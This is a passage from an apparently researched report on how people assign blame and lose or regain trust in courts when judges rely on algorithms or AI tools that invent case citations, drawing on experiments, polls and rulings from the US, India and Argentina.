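Findings also conflict on whether people see algorithms as less prejudiced. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies with 1,252 people, which found that people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. Bigman worked on both projects, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the conflict.

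Research on companies also finds some leniency toward algorithms. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) predicted in *When Algorithms Fail* that customers would think less badly of a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human's. *When Algorithms Go Bad* (American Marketing Association, 2021) reports that people were more forgiving of algorithms, but less so when the algorithm could learn, or when its task was subjective or involved interacting with people. All of these conditions fit a chatbot that drafts legal reasoning better than they fit a simple formula.

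The hiring studies' findings on sexism apply only partly to invented precedents. Few people would think that either a judge or a chatbot made up a case out of malice, so a lack of malice would do little to make the chatbot seem more innocent than the judge. People are more likely to allege carelessness, and they can accuse only a human of that. A risk score that treats Black defendants more harshly would be a closer match to the hiring studies.

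### When a human and a machine both fail

In a typical court incident, the AI tool cites a case that doesn't exist and the judge doesn't notice. The closest parallel outside the courts is a crash in a car that a person and a computer drive together.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* summarizes research by Awad and colleagues on crashes in cars where a human and a machine share the driving. When only one of them made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries might therefore hold the person at the wheel responsible for a fault in the product, letting car makers off too lightly.

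People may blame the human even when the human could have done little. Researchers at TU Delft found that drivers of partly automated cars got most of the blame for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided, as IO+'s *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid* reports.

The American Marketing Association advises companies not to publicize human supervision of an algorithm after the algorithm has caused harm, even if the supervision works. In marketing research, customers reacted less negatively when the company said that other technology was supervising the algorithm, possibly because mentioning a human supervisor gives people someone to blame. Courts can hardly follow this advice, because their main defense of AI is that a human judge remains in charge.

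### Blame for judges who use risk scores

Legal scholars worried that judges who want to avoid criticism would follow an algorithm's risk score even when they think it is wrong. If a judge released a defendant rated dangerous who then hurt someone, reporters would find the score, and the judge would have to explain ignoring it. A judge who followed the score could point to it to justify the decision.

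Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way. They ran two experiments on three samples chosen to resemble the US population, and registered their predictions in advance. The first sample's answers had come in just before the registration, but the researchers say they had not looked at them.

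In every version of the story, a judge gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then caused another accident and killed a pedestrian. The first experiment had seven versions. The judge decided without advice in one, and in the other six was advised by an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both, either to grant probation or to imprison the driver. Participants rated how much they blamed each of those involved, from 1 to 10. The two samples had 923 and 1,842 people.

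The researchers predicted that a judge who followed the algorithm would get less blame than one who decided alone, and that a judge who ignored it would get more. Contrary to the first prediction, people blamed the judge who followed the algorithm slightly more, by about 9% of the scale, or roughly 0.8 points out of 10. They also blamed the judge who ignored the algorithm's warning more, by about 6% of the scale. The two increases did not differ significantly.

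Following or ignoring the algorithm had much the same effect as following or ignoring the probation officer, or both advisers. People did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

All the increases were small, and the advice did not affect whether people would vote for the judge. Ozer and colleagues note that the stories with advice were also worded differently from the story without it, which could have affected the answers.

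The second experiment, in March 2022, used 1,423 new participants and only three versions: the judge received no advice, followed the algorithm or ignored it. Blame moved in the same directions as before, but the changes were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion from both experiments is that following an algorithm does not protect a judge from public blame, though the evidence that it increases blame is weak.

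Participants who trusted experts the most blamed the judge who ignored the algorithm about 33% more than those who trusted them the least. Ignoring the algorithm did not increase blame overall, because most participants did not trust experts enough. Many seem to have thought that a judge was entitled to reject the advice.

Some people felt that a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on personal judgment, and those people assigned more blame. One participant said of judges that "they hold the office". The researchers estimated that this feeling accounted for about 66% of the extra blame, but the extra blame in this experiment was tiny. The feeling accounted for 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the total was about 0.026, or less than a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. The explanation is plausible and matches the concern that a judge who signs off on a machine's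 work has not really decided the case, but this experiment is thin evidence for it.

Every judge in these stories made a decision that ended in a death, so the experiments compare blame after a bad outcome but don't measure how much trust each judge lost by making the mistake. They also cover only mistaken releases, not unnecessary imprisonment.

### Do judges expect algorithms to protect them?

Judges may follow an algorithm to protect themselves from blame, even if the public wouldn't blame them any less. The best evidence is *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a study of bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013.

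Kentucky has scored defendants' risk before trial since 1976. The version in use from March 2011 gave defendants a total of 0 to 24 points for various risk factors. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, 0 to 5 was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. At first, judges received this information without a recommendation. In June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges not demand money for release when the risk was low or moderate. The state did not change how it calculated risk.

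This let Albright separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. If judges used the algorithm only for information, a recommendation with no new information should not have changed their decisions. If they also cared about who would be blamed for a bad release, an official recommendation could make leniency safer for them.

Albright estimated the effect by comparing how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation, with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who didn't. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% in the first group. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, before and after the change, and found an increase of about 40%.

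These figures are somewhat too high because the policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff. For example, if judges would have released 40 out of 100 such defendants without demanding money, the recommendation would raise that number to between 52 and 56. An earlier version of the study, Albright (2024), put the increase at 50%, which is the figure Ozer and colleagues cite.

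Albright then checked cases in which defendants faced only minor charges and had no risk factors. These defendants were obviously low risk, so the risk level could hardly have given the judge new information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

The recommendation changed what judges did, but the study can't show why, and nobody asked the judges about their reasons. Albright suggests that judges felt less exposed because some of the blame for a bad release would go to whoever designed the recommendation. They may also have treated the recommendation as a sign of what the state wanted, or taken the easier option when they had only minutes for each decision.

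Albright's explanation and the results from Ozer and colleagues can both be right. Judges may overestimate how much the public will excuse them, or they may worry about prosecutors, reporters, senior judges and officials who handle complaints, whom Ozer and colleagues did not study. A colleague who knows the official guidance might be more understanding than a voter who knows only that somebody died.

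In late 2022, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law for *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (2025). These professionals expressed doubts about AI, but when forecasting whether someone would reoffend, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to that of their peers or an experienced judge. For sentencing, they relied most on prosecutors and probation officers, and about as much on an algorithm as on a judge.

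Mistaken recommendations can influence judges whether or not they come from AI. Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a punishment based on the details of a case. Officials sometimes miscalculated the recommendation, and judges gave longer sentences when it was too high and shorter ones when it was too low.

### Would people react the same way to an invented citation?

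The machines in these experiments made predictions, sorted applications or drove cars, but none wrote text. An invented citation also differs from a bad risk prediction in ways that should affect how people assign blame.

The biggest difference is that a judge can look up whether a cited case exists, but not whether a defendant will drive drunk next year. Even a sensible decision to release someone can end badly, so the judge in Ozer and colleagues' story may only have been unlucky. A judge who cites a fake case has skipped a basic check. If people blame drivers for crashes they couldn't have avoided, they are unlikely to excuse a judge for a mistake that was easy to avoid.

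Blame also depends on whether anyone had approved the tool. Kentucky gave its judges the risk score and, from 2011, told them what to do with it. A judge who followed the recommendation could fairly say that the state shared responsibility. A judge who pastes text from a public chatbot usually can't cite such a policy, and may have violated one by using the chatbot. Some judiciaries, such as Rio de Janeiro's, now supply the tool themselves, and people there might spread the blame more widely.

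On the other hand, the harm is often smaller than in Ozer and colleagues' story, where a pedestrian died. Many invented citations don't affect the result of a case, and people may find a fake case in a contract dispute funny or embarrassing and feel little anger. In the experiment by Renier and colleagues, though, the gap in blame between the human and the algorithm was about the same whether the consequences for John were mild or severe.

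Judges may hope to pass some of the blame to their staff, as when Neals and Wingate attributed their errors to an intern and a clerk. The probation officer results suggest that this would not help much with the public, since bad advice from an experienced human did not reduce the blame on the judge. But the officer in that story gave an honest opinion that the judge chose to follow. People might feel some sympathy for a judge whose intern secretly used ChatGPT against the rules, though they could also ask why nobody checked the intern's work.

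A fair test would compare equally careless judges and include versions without an error. For each source of a false citation, such as a chatbot, a clerk or a lawyer's brief, some participants would instead read about a judge who used the same source and cited a real case. Without these versions, researchers would again be measuring a general dislike of AI along with the reaction to the mistake. They should also ask separately how much people blame the judge, the helper and the company that made the chatbot, since blaming one does not seem to reduce blame for the others.

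## Does one exposed error lower trust in the courts as a whole?

If a judge cites a precedent that a chatbot invented, the public will probably blame the judge. People might also become more suspicious of other judges, other AI tools or the whole court system. No published experiment seems to have tested this spillover directly, by comparing how AI and human errors in rulings affect trust in the courts. The court studies in Biały and colleagues' review measured whether people accept AI in the first place. In one, a 2018 Pew poll, 56% of Americans thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for people up for parole.

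The closest evidence comes from experiments on government algorithms, judicial scandals and wrongful convictions. It suggests that one exposed error would badly damage the judge's reputation and make people warier of AI in other offices, but would barely reduce loyalty to the courts. Repeated errors could do more harm.

### From one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, report 13 experiments with 3,724 people on how far distrust spreads after a government office makes a mistake. In the first, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had miscalculated her hours, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky.

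On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person. The gap was about the same in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as similar to one another. In another experiment, participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for people in the same job. How much participants knew about AI made no difference. People who were uneasy about new technology generalized more from an algorithm's failure, and those who were comfortable with it showed no clear gap.

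None of these experiments had a group that read about no failure, so some of the gap could come from what people already thought of algorithms. One experiment partly addressed this problem by having some participants read that states hire different contractors and that their algorithms have little in common. If people simply disliked algorithms, this information should not have mattered much, but the gap between the algorithm and the person shrank from 0.89 points to 0.19. However, the wording was heavy-handed and may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

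A court could not honestly give the same reassurance about chatbots. Two states' benefits systems may have nothing in common, but judges in both states may use the same version of ChatGPT. If it invented a case for one judge, the other would have good reason to worry about getting the same kind of error.

People may still draw too broad a conclusion about what the tool can do. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people infer too much when AI fails at something humans find easy. Lawyers can easily avoid making up a case, so someone who hears that a chatbot made one up may decide that it can't be trusted to summarize a transcript either, even though a model that is bad at recalling citations can still be good at summarizing a text it is given.

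In another of the experiments, the spillover disappeared when the algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Participants who had read that an algorithm in Michigan got most disability benefits wrong rated the chance of errors in Ohio at 5.39 if an algorithm made the final decision there, but at 4.30 if it assisted a person. Those who had read about a human failure in Michigan rated the chance of errors by a human in Ohio at 4.60.

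This seems encouraging for courts, which promise that a judge will always decide, but that promise should be less convincing after a judge signs a ruling that cites a fake case, because human oversight has already failed. The Michigan algorithm had worked alone, so nothing in the story suggested that oversight might fail.

### Distrust of AI and distrust of courts

A person can think chatbots are useless for legal research and still trust judges. The most direct evidence that an algorithm's failure lowers trust in an institution comes from a smaller experiment by Longoni and colleagues with 200 people. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person working for a Pennsylvania county's police had failed to monitor and prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 after the algorithm's failure and 4.02 after the person's,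 a difference of more than one standard deviation.

However, the question was how much people would trust the Rhode Island police *if they used an algorithm* (or a person) for this work. Many participants may simply have disliked the idea of software watching for child abuse. The mistakes they expected in Rhode Island accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in trust. Three other experiments have the same weakness. After an algorithm failed elsewhere, people were less willing to apply for benefits or consumer protection from their own state, by half a point to one point out of 7. But they were imagining that their state used an algorithm too.

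These results therefore apply best to courts that people know or suspect use AI. A court that doesn't use AI might avoid the loss of trust, but only if the public knows this.

A recent poll shows that some voters trust their state courts despite being pessimistic about AI in them. In the November 2025 survey by the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), 62% of voters expressed a great deal of trust or some trust in their state courts, and 51% were pessimistic about AI in court, according to NCSC's *State of the State Courts* (2025). 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong* reports that only 31% thought AI would help the courts. Because 62% and 51% add up to 113%, at least 13% of voters must have held both views.

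The true overlap is probably larger. But the pessimistic statement combined two claims, one about uncaught mistakes and one that AI would make decisions harder to trust, and some people may have agreed with only one of them.

### What a judge's scandal does to the courts

Research on judicial scandals measures loyalty to courts more directly, though the scandals don't involve AI. *Your Honor's Misdeeds* (Boston, Kassow and colleagues, 2023) tested in three experiments whether one judge's misconduct damages the courts.

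In January 2020, about 1,400 Americans read about John Clark, a fictional judge confirmed to the US Supreme Court. Some read only that senators had questioned him. Others also read that he had sexually harassed women at his courthouse, ruled in cases where his brother's law firm represented one side, or failed to pay taxes for a housekeeper. In August 2020, about 1,650 people read a news story about Riley Emerson, a fictional federal appeals judge. Some read that Emerson had refused to step down over similar accusations, while a comparison group read that Emerson had stayed on after a cancer diagnosis.

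Participants said whether they approved of the judge serving. They also responded to six standard statements that measure diffuse support for the Supreme Court or the federal courts. The researchers scored these responses from 0 to 1, where 1 means a supportive answer to all six. The table shows the results without a scandal and the change each scandal caused.

| Scandal | Approval of Clark | Loyalty to the Supreme Court | Approval of Emerson | Loyalty to the federal courts |
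|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0.63 | 69% | 0.47 |
| Brother's law firm | −35 points | −0.04 | −29 points | −0.02 |
| Sexual harassment | −46 points | −0.02 | −24 points | −0.05 |
| Unpaid taxes | −24 points | −0.02 | −25 points | −0.02 |

Approval of the judge fell sharply in every case, while loyalty to the courts hardly changed. The only statistically significant drop in loyalty in the main analysis was 0.05, for sexual harassment by Emerson. Boston and colleagues conclude that the public blames the judge rather than the courts.

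That may be slightly too optimistic, because all six changes in loyalty are negative. They average a drop of nearly 0.03, with a margin of error of a little over 0.02 by a rough calculation from the published figures. The scandals therefore probably reduced loyalty slightly, by about as much as if one person in six had changed one of their six answers.

A large drop in loyalty would almost certainly have shown up. In their appendix, Boston and colleagues write that they could reliably detect changes of 0.19 to 0.21 on the loyalty scale, which would make the experiments rather insensitive. But the usual calculation for groups of this size gives those same numbers in standard deviations. If the appendix's figures are in standard deviations too, the experiments could detect drops of about 0.05 or 0.06 on the scale.

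The third experiment tested for longer-lasting effects. About 850 people read a story about a real Supreme Court decision on jury verdicts, with either Neil Gorsuch or Brett Kavanaugh named as its author. Kavanaugh had faced accusations of sexual assault during his confirmation in 2018, but the story did not mention them. Naming him did not reduce approval of the decision or loyalty to the Court. People may have forgotten the accusations or thought them irrelevant to a case about juries. Either way, an accused judge's name alone doesn't seem to reduce support for later rulings much.

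The conflict of interest is the misconduct in these stories most like an AI error, because it affected the judge's rulings. It lowered approval of Clark and Emerson by about 30 points each, but it lowered loyalty no more than the other accusations did. A judge who trusts a chatbot is careless rather than corrupt, so approval of that judge might fall less.

An AI error might do more damage to the courts, though, because unlike a judge's failure to pay a housekeeper's taxes, it shows something about how courts write rulings. Someone who reads about a fake precedent learns that nobody checked the ruling, and might reasonably wonder how many others went out unchecked.

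### One case or a total

Wrongful convictions are more like AI errors than scandals are, because they are mistakes in the courts' own work. *Framing innocence* (Norris and Mullinix, 2020) reports two survey experiments on how Americans react to wrongful convictions. In one, participants read how many convicted people had later been exonerated, a story about one innocent person, both, or neither.

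The numbers reduced trust in the justice system, but the story had little effect on it. The story changed people's views on the death penalty more than the numbers did. Only the story made people more worried about wrongful convictions and more supportive of police reform.

Mullinix explains in the University of Kansas' *Public opinion on wrongful convictions swayed by entertainment series, study finds* (2019) that numbers make people think about society in general, while a story makes them think about a particular person and want something done. Each experiment had more than 1,000 participants.

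This fits the scandal results. A news report about one judge and one fake citation is a story about a single case, so most readers will probably treat it as that judge's problem.

Mullinix has also said that people who see stories about wrongful convictions become "less confident that the justice system always gets it right", according to the University of Kansas' *New book explores how political ideology affects public opinion on wrongful convictions* (2023). But people can learn that courts sometimes convict the innocent and still trust them about as much as before. Similarly, people who learn of an AI error in a ruling could stop believing that judges check every citation, but still not want judges replaced.

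People don't always lose trust in whoever caused the mistake. George Mason University's *Mason researcher tackles 'The Politics of Innocence' in new book* (2024) reports that in later work with William Hicks, Norris and Mullinix told people what the police had done to cause wrongful convictions, but this did not reduce their trust in the police. Attitudes to the police seem to be more entrenched than attitudes to the justice system. So if a lawyer's fake case ends up in a judge's order, as happened in Georgia, the public might not lose trust in lawyers.

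### The polls before and after 2025

The best-known AI errors by judges came to light in 2025. Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their rulings in July, and in October they blamed their staff's use of AI. If such errors reduce trust in courts generally, polls might show a drop around that time.

| Poll | Before the October letters | After |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC: trust in state courts | 63% (December 2024) | 62% (November 2025) |
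| Gallup: trust in the federal judicial branch | 49% (September 2025) | 46% at most (September 2026) |
| Gallup: approval of the Supreme Court | 39% (July 2025) | 33% (July 2026) |

The NCSC polls show a one-point drop in confidence, but their samples are too small to establish whether confidence changed. NCSC's *State of the State Courts 2024* (2024) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters, and the next survey, of the same size, took place about three weeks after the judges' letters. The margin of error on the change between the two is about four points, so the result is compatible with anything from a five-point fall to a three-point rise. The surveys also mainly track state courts, while both judges sit in federal ones. In the 2025 survey, 52% had confidence in the federal courts and 51% in the Supreme Court.

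NCSC connects the public's pessimism about AI with news of hallucinations in briefs and court opinions. The news may well have contributed, but a survey taken only once can't show that. Asking the same question before and after the incidents would at least have shown whether pessimism rose.

The Gallup polls suggest the opposite, because trust in the judicial branch reached a record low within a year of the letters. In September 2025, Gallup found that 49% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in it. A year later, 54% had little or none (Lotz, 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*).

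Politics is a much better explanation than AI. This measure first fell below half in September 2022, before ChatGPT existed and three months after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that had protected abortion rights. Only 23% of Democrats now trust the judicial branch, down from 58% in 2020. The question also includes the phrase "headed by the Supreme Court", so people may be thinking of the justices rather than a trial judge in New Jersey.

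The more recent drop in approval of the Supreme Court came mostly from Republicans, according to Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026). During the year, the Court had ruled against President Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship. A Pew survey found that half of Americans viewed the Court unfavorably (Van Green, 2026, *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low*).

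Trust in the lower federal courts, where Neals and Wingate work, had also weakened before anyone knew about their rulings. By March 2025, Americans trusted those courts about as little as the Supreme Court, according to *To Know Courts Is to Love Them?*, although earlier research had usually found more trust in the lower courts. A low rating in 2026 therefore doesn't show that AI errors lowered trust.

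Other explanations can also fit the same decline. An article in the National Law Review cites a fall in confidence in the courts from 59% to 35% since 2020 and attributes it partly to overloaded courts, which it says handle 66 million filings a year. Overload may be part of the cause, but the decline alone is no better evidence for that than for an effect of AI.

### Why the polls can't detect one error

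Even if politics had stood still, an ordinary poll would almost certainly miss the effect of one exposed error because so few people hear about it. Suppose that 60% of the public trusts the courts, that 10% of the public hears about the error, and that the share who trust the courts falls by 5 percentage points among those who hear. The change in the total is

0.10 × 5 = 0.5 percentage points.

Trust in the whole population would fall from 60% to 59.5%. The number of people that a pollster needs in each survey to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall, at the usual 5% significance level, is

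n ≈ 7.85 × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.595 × 0.405] ÷ 0.005² ≈ 151,000.

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. The terms in brackets measure how much answers vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the change. NCSC surveys 1,000 people.

Two surveys of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a change in trust of about 6 points. If only 10% of the public heard about the error, a fall that large would require nearly everyone among them who had trusted the courts to stop trusting them.

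The 10% and 5-point figures are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If 20% of people heard about the error and their trust fell by the same 5 points, overall trust would fall by one point, and each survey would still need about 38,000 people to detect the drop.

An experiment needs far fewer people because everyone in one of its groups reads about the error. Researchers would need about 1,500 people in each of two groups to detect the same 5-point drop. Only a tenth of the poll's respondents have heard the news, so the average drop across the poll is a tenth as large. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so the poll needs a hundred times as many people.

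Pollsters could do better by interviewing the same people before and after an incident and asking whether they had heard about it. If people's two answers correlate at 0.5, a survey of about 8,400 people could detect a 5-point drop among the 10% who had heard, compared with everyone else. Some doubt about the cause would remain, because people who follow news about judges may also react more strongly to other court news. Two polls of 151,000 people each could measure a half-point drop, but they would leave more doubt because they couldn't show whether an invented citation or a Supreme Court ruling had caused it.

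### When errors pile up

The effect of many errors depends on who hears about them and whether each one lowers trust further. Suppose ten incidents are each known to 10% of the public, and the first one a person hears about lowers their trust by 5 points, as before.

| Assumption | Share who hear of at least one | Fall in overall trust |
|---|---|---|
| The same people hear about all ten, and only the first affects them | 10% | 0.5 points |
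| A new random 10% hears about each, and only the first that a person hears about matters | 65% | 3.3 points |
| Each incident costs another 5 points among those who hear about it | 10% to 65% or more | 5 points |

All three assume that nobody recovers any trust between incidents. If people forget within a few months, as they may have with Kavanaugh, the total loss would be smaller.

The effect could also grow with repetition. Someone who hears about one fake citation can blame a careless judge. After ten, each from a different court, that explanation is harder to believe, and the obvious alternative is that courts in general don't check their rulings. Boston and colleagues warn that their reassuring results apply to isolated scandals. They argue that if misconduct became common, the public might think less of the courts, and should.

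Studies of past scandals suggest that people can lose trust in an institution when the trouble is widespread or involves their own area. Boston and colleagues cite Bowler and Karp's research on the 1990s scandal over the US House of Representatives' bank. People rated Congress lower if they had heard about the scandal and their own representative was involved. By the same logic, Wingate's order might have lowered trust in the courts more in Mississippi than elsewhere, but a national poll would include too few Mississippians to show it.

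People could get used to AI errors, as the experiments by Tariq and colleagues suggest. Voters who already expected AI to make mistakes in court may have lost some trust before the first incident, or decided that such mistakes are tolerable.

If the results on wrongful convictions carry over, a widely reported count of AI errors could reduce trust in courts more than any one incident. The easiest count to find is Charlotin's total of more than 2,000 decisions. Readers could mistake these for 2,000 faulty rulings if a headline didn't mention that the courts caught nearly all of the fakes.

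## Do corrections, explanations and annulments restore trust?

A court that learns of an AI error in a ruling can apologize, explain what happened, correct the text, or annul the decision and start again. Psychologists have found that an apology works better after an honest mistake than after deliberate wrongdoing, and that it usually restores only part of the lost trust. Nobody seems to have tested whether annulling a ruling restores trust in a court. Judges have still had to decide how to treat such rulings, and India's Supreme Court and the top court of Argentina's Chubut province chose nearly opposite rules.

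### When an apology works

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tried to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether someone who has lost people's trust should apologize or deny the accusation. An apology admits guilt but signals that the person will try to do better, whereas a denial leaves guilt in doubt but offers no sign of change.

They predicted that the better choice depends on what people think went wrong. People treat one failure of competence as weak evidence of incompetence, because even a good translator sometimes misreads a sentence. They treat one failure of integrity as strong evidence of dishonesty, because they assume an honest cashier would never steal. Admitting a mistake should therefore do little harm, and promising to improve should help, whereas admitting a theft confirms dishonesty, which a promise can hardly make up for.

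In the first experiment, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter confronted the applicant with a rumor from her last job that she had understated a client's income on a tax return. In one version she had supposedly not known the tax rules, and in another she had supposedly done it on purpose. She then either apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

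The apology generally worked better for ignorance, and the denial for cheating. This pattern appeared in how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. It did not appear in their ratings of her competence or a general measure of their willingness to rely on her.

The second experiment, with 444 students, added a memo saying that the state accountancy board had investigated the accountant and found her either guilty or innocent. When the board found her guilty, she scored better on all five measures if she had apologized than if she had denied it. But if she had cheated on purpose, lying about it made almost no difference on most measures, probably because the students already thought so badly of her.

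A judge who has cited a fake case is in much the same position as the applicant whom the board found guilty, because anyone can look up the citation. The judge can still deny the use of AI, which is more embarrassing, since outsiders rarely know who used which tool. Judge Wingate in Mississippi, for example, called his errors "clerical" before he admitted that a clerk had used AI.

Even the better response did not fully restore trust. Kim and colleagues had asked 71 other students to rate the applicant just before and just after the accusation. The students in the first experiment, who also heard her response, trusted her much more than the other students did just after the accusation, but generally less than the other students did before it. The comparison is rough because these were different students, and they were all judging a stranger within minutes. Kurt Dirks, one of the researchers,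 explained in Washington University's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that people give a dishonest act more weight than any later show of repentance.

Fuoli et al. note that experts on corporate crises have generally thought apology the best way to restore a company's image, while experiments on trust between individuals have repeatedly found that apologizing can do more harm than denial. A court is somewhere between the two, because the judge who made the mistake can apologize, but a different judge usually decides what happens to the ruling.

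### Is an unchecked AI draft a blunder or a breach of trust?

The clearest case of a judge unknowingly citing fake precedents comes from Vijayawada, a city in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. In August 2025, a trial judge there cited four precedents that do not exist, one of them dated 1071. When the state's High Court asked her to explain, she replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time, had believed the citations were real and would be more careful in future.

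Her reply appears in the Andhra Pradesh High Court's ruling in *Unknown vs Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2026). The case's real name is *Gummadi Usha Rani*, and a legal website seems to have taken the other title from an English case that the ruling discusses. She admitted the mistake, blamed it on inexperience and promised to change, which is much like the apology that worked best in the experiments. The High Court accepted her explanation.

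A month later, the Supreme Court of India took a harsher view. In *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), two judges declared that basing a decision on fake judgments is "misconduct" and not merely an error. In Kim and colleagues' terms, they treated the mistake as a failure of integrity rather than competence.

Labeling fake citations as misconduct could affect how well an apology works. In the experiments, the applicant had always filed the same faulty tax return, and only the reason for it changed. If the public sees fake citations as misconduct, a judge's apology may confirm that view without reassuring people much. But treating the judge strictly might reassure them that the court system takes the problem seriously. The experiments measured trust in one person, so they can't show whether an institution gains trust by condemning one of its members.

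Ignorance will also become a weaker excuse. Lawyers and judges have been reading about invented cases since 2023, so a judge who cites one now has probably heard the warnings. Skipping the check despite knowing the risk is careless, and carelessness doesn't fit neatly into either of the two categories. People may see it as a lapse by a busy person, but they may also see it as a broken promise, because a judge who signs a ruling tells the parties that he or she stands behind its reasoning. Hiding the cause afterwards is easier to classify, because it is a choice to mislead.

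A judge who apologizes for a chatbot's mistake can't promise that the chatbot will stop inventing cases, whereas an accountant who apologizes for a tax error can promise to learn the tax code. The judge's apology should therefore be more convincing if it is about the judge's own conduct, such as a promise to open every cited case before signing a ruling.

### India: annul every decision that contains fake material

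The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026) began as a dispute over loans that Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed for another company, which stopped paying. In August 2024, the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai allowed the bank to start insolvency proceedings against Essel. A suspended director of Essel appealed, arguing that a corporate restructuring had moved the liability to a different company. An appeal tribunal ruled against her in September 2025.

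The first tribunal had relied on six precedents, and the appeal tribunal listed them in its own decision without noticing that there was something wrong with all six. The Supreme Court checked each one:

| Precedent | What the Supreme Court found |
|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure* | The citation belongs to a real case with a different name, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
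| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India* | Real citation, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate* | The citation does not exist |
| *V.S. Dempo v. Reliance Communications* | The citation does not exist |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty* | Real citation, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India* | The citation does not exist |

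The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research.

On July 2, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions. It held that courts must annul a decision "even if an iota of fake or hallucinated material enters the decision-making process". Such a decision is void, whether or not the material affected the result. The judges compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands in Bhopal in 1984, because nobody notices the danger until it is too late.

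The Supreme Court sent the case back to the first tribunal, asked it to decide preferably within two weeks, and expressed no opinion on who should win. The bank may well win again, because the appeal tribunal had also relied on a genuine clause in the guarantee that kept the guarantee in force if Essel merged with another company.

The "iota" rule rejects the approach the Andhra Pradesh High Court had taken in January. The case there concerned a report by an advocate commissioner, a lawyer the court had appointed to inspect a property. The defendants wanted the trial judge to throw out the report, and she refused, citing the four fake cases. The High Court upheld her order because she had applied the right legal principles. It would have intervened only if the fake cases had led her to apply the wrong law or misapply the law.

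When the Supreme Court took up that case in February, it temporarily barred the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the judges remarked at a hearing in May that parties can't just rely on AI material and apologize for it later. It also reports that a litigant had supplied the fake cases, which conflicts with the trial judge's own admission.

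### Chubut: annul only for concrete harm

In the Argentine case, a judge in the town of Esquel sentenced a man in June 2025 to two and a half years in prison for breaking into an apartment and taking 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. The case against him relied heavily on footage from neighbors' security cameras. A police officer identified him from the footage, and an expert compared it with photographs of him and his car. His lawyer argued that both the footage and the expert's report were invalid.

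The judge rejected these arguments in the fourth part of the judgment. Just above it was a sentence in Spanish that a chatbot had evidently written: "Here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel annulled a man's conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge. His lawyer had not complained about AI, but the appeal judges noticed the chatbot text in the ruling themselves. Chubut allows judges to use generative AI if they check the output, protect personal data and make the decision themselves. The appeal judges couldn't tell whether the trial judge had asked the chatbot to polish his own reasoning or to come up with it. They also couldn't tell what sources the reasoning rested on, because the chatbot had removed the citations. In their view, a convicted person can't properly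 challenge reasons of unknown origin.

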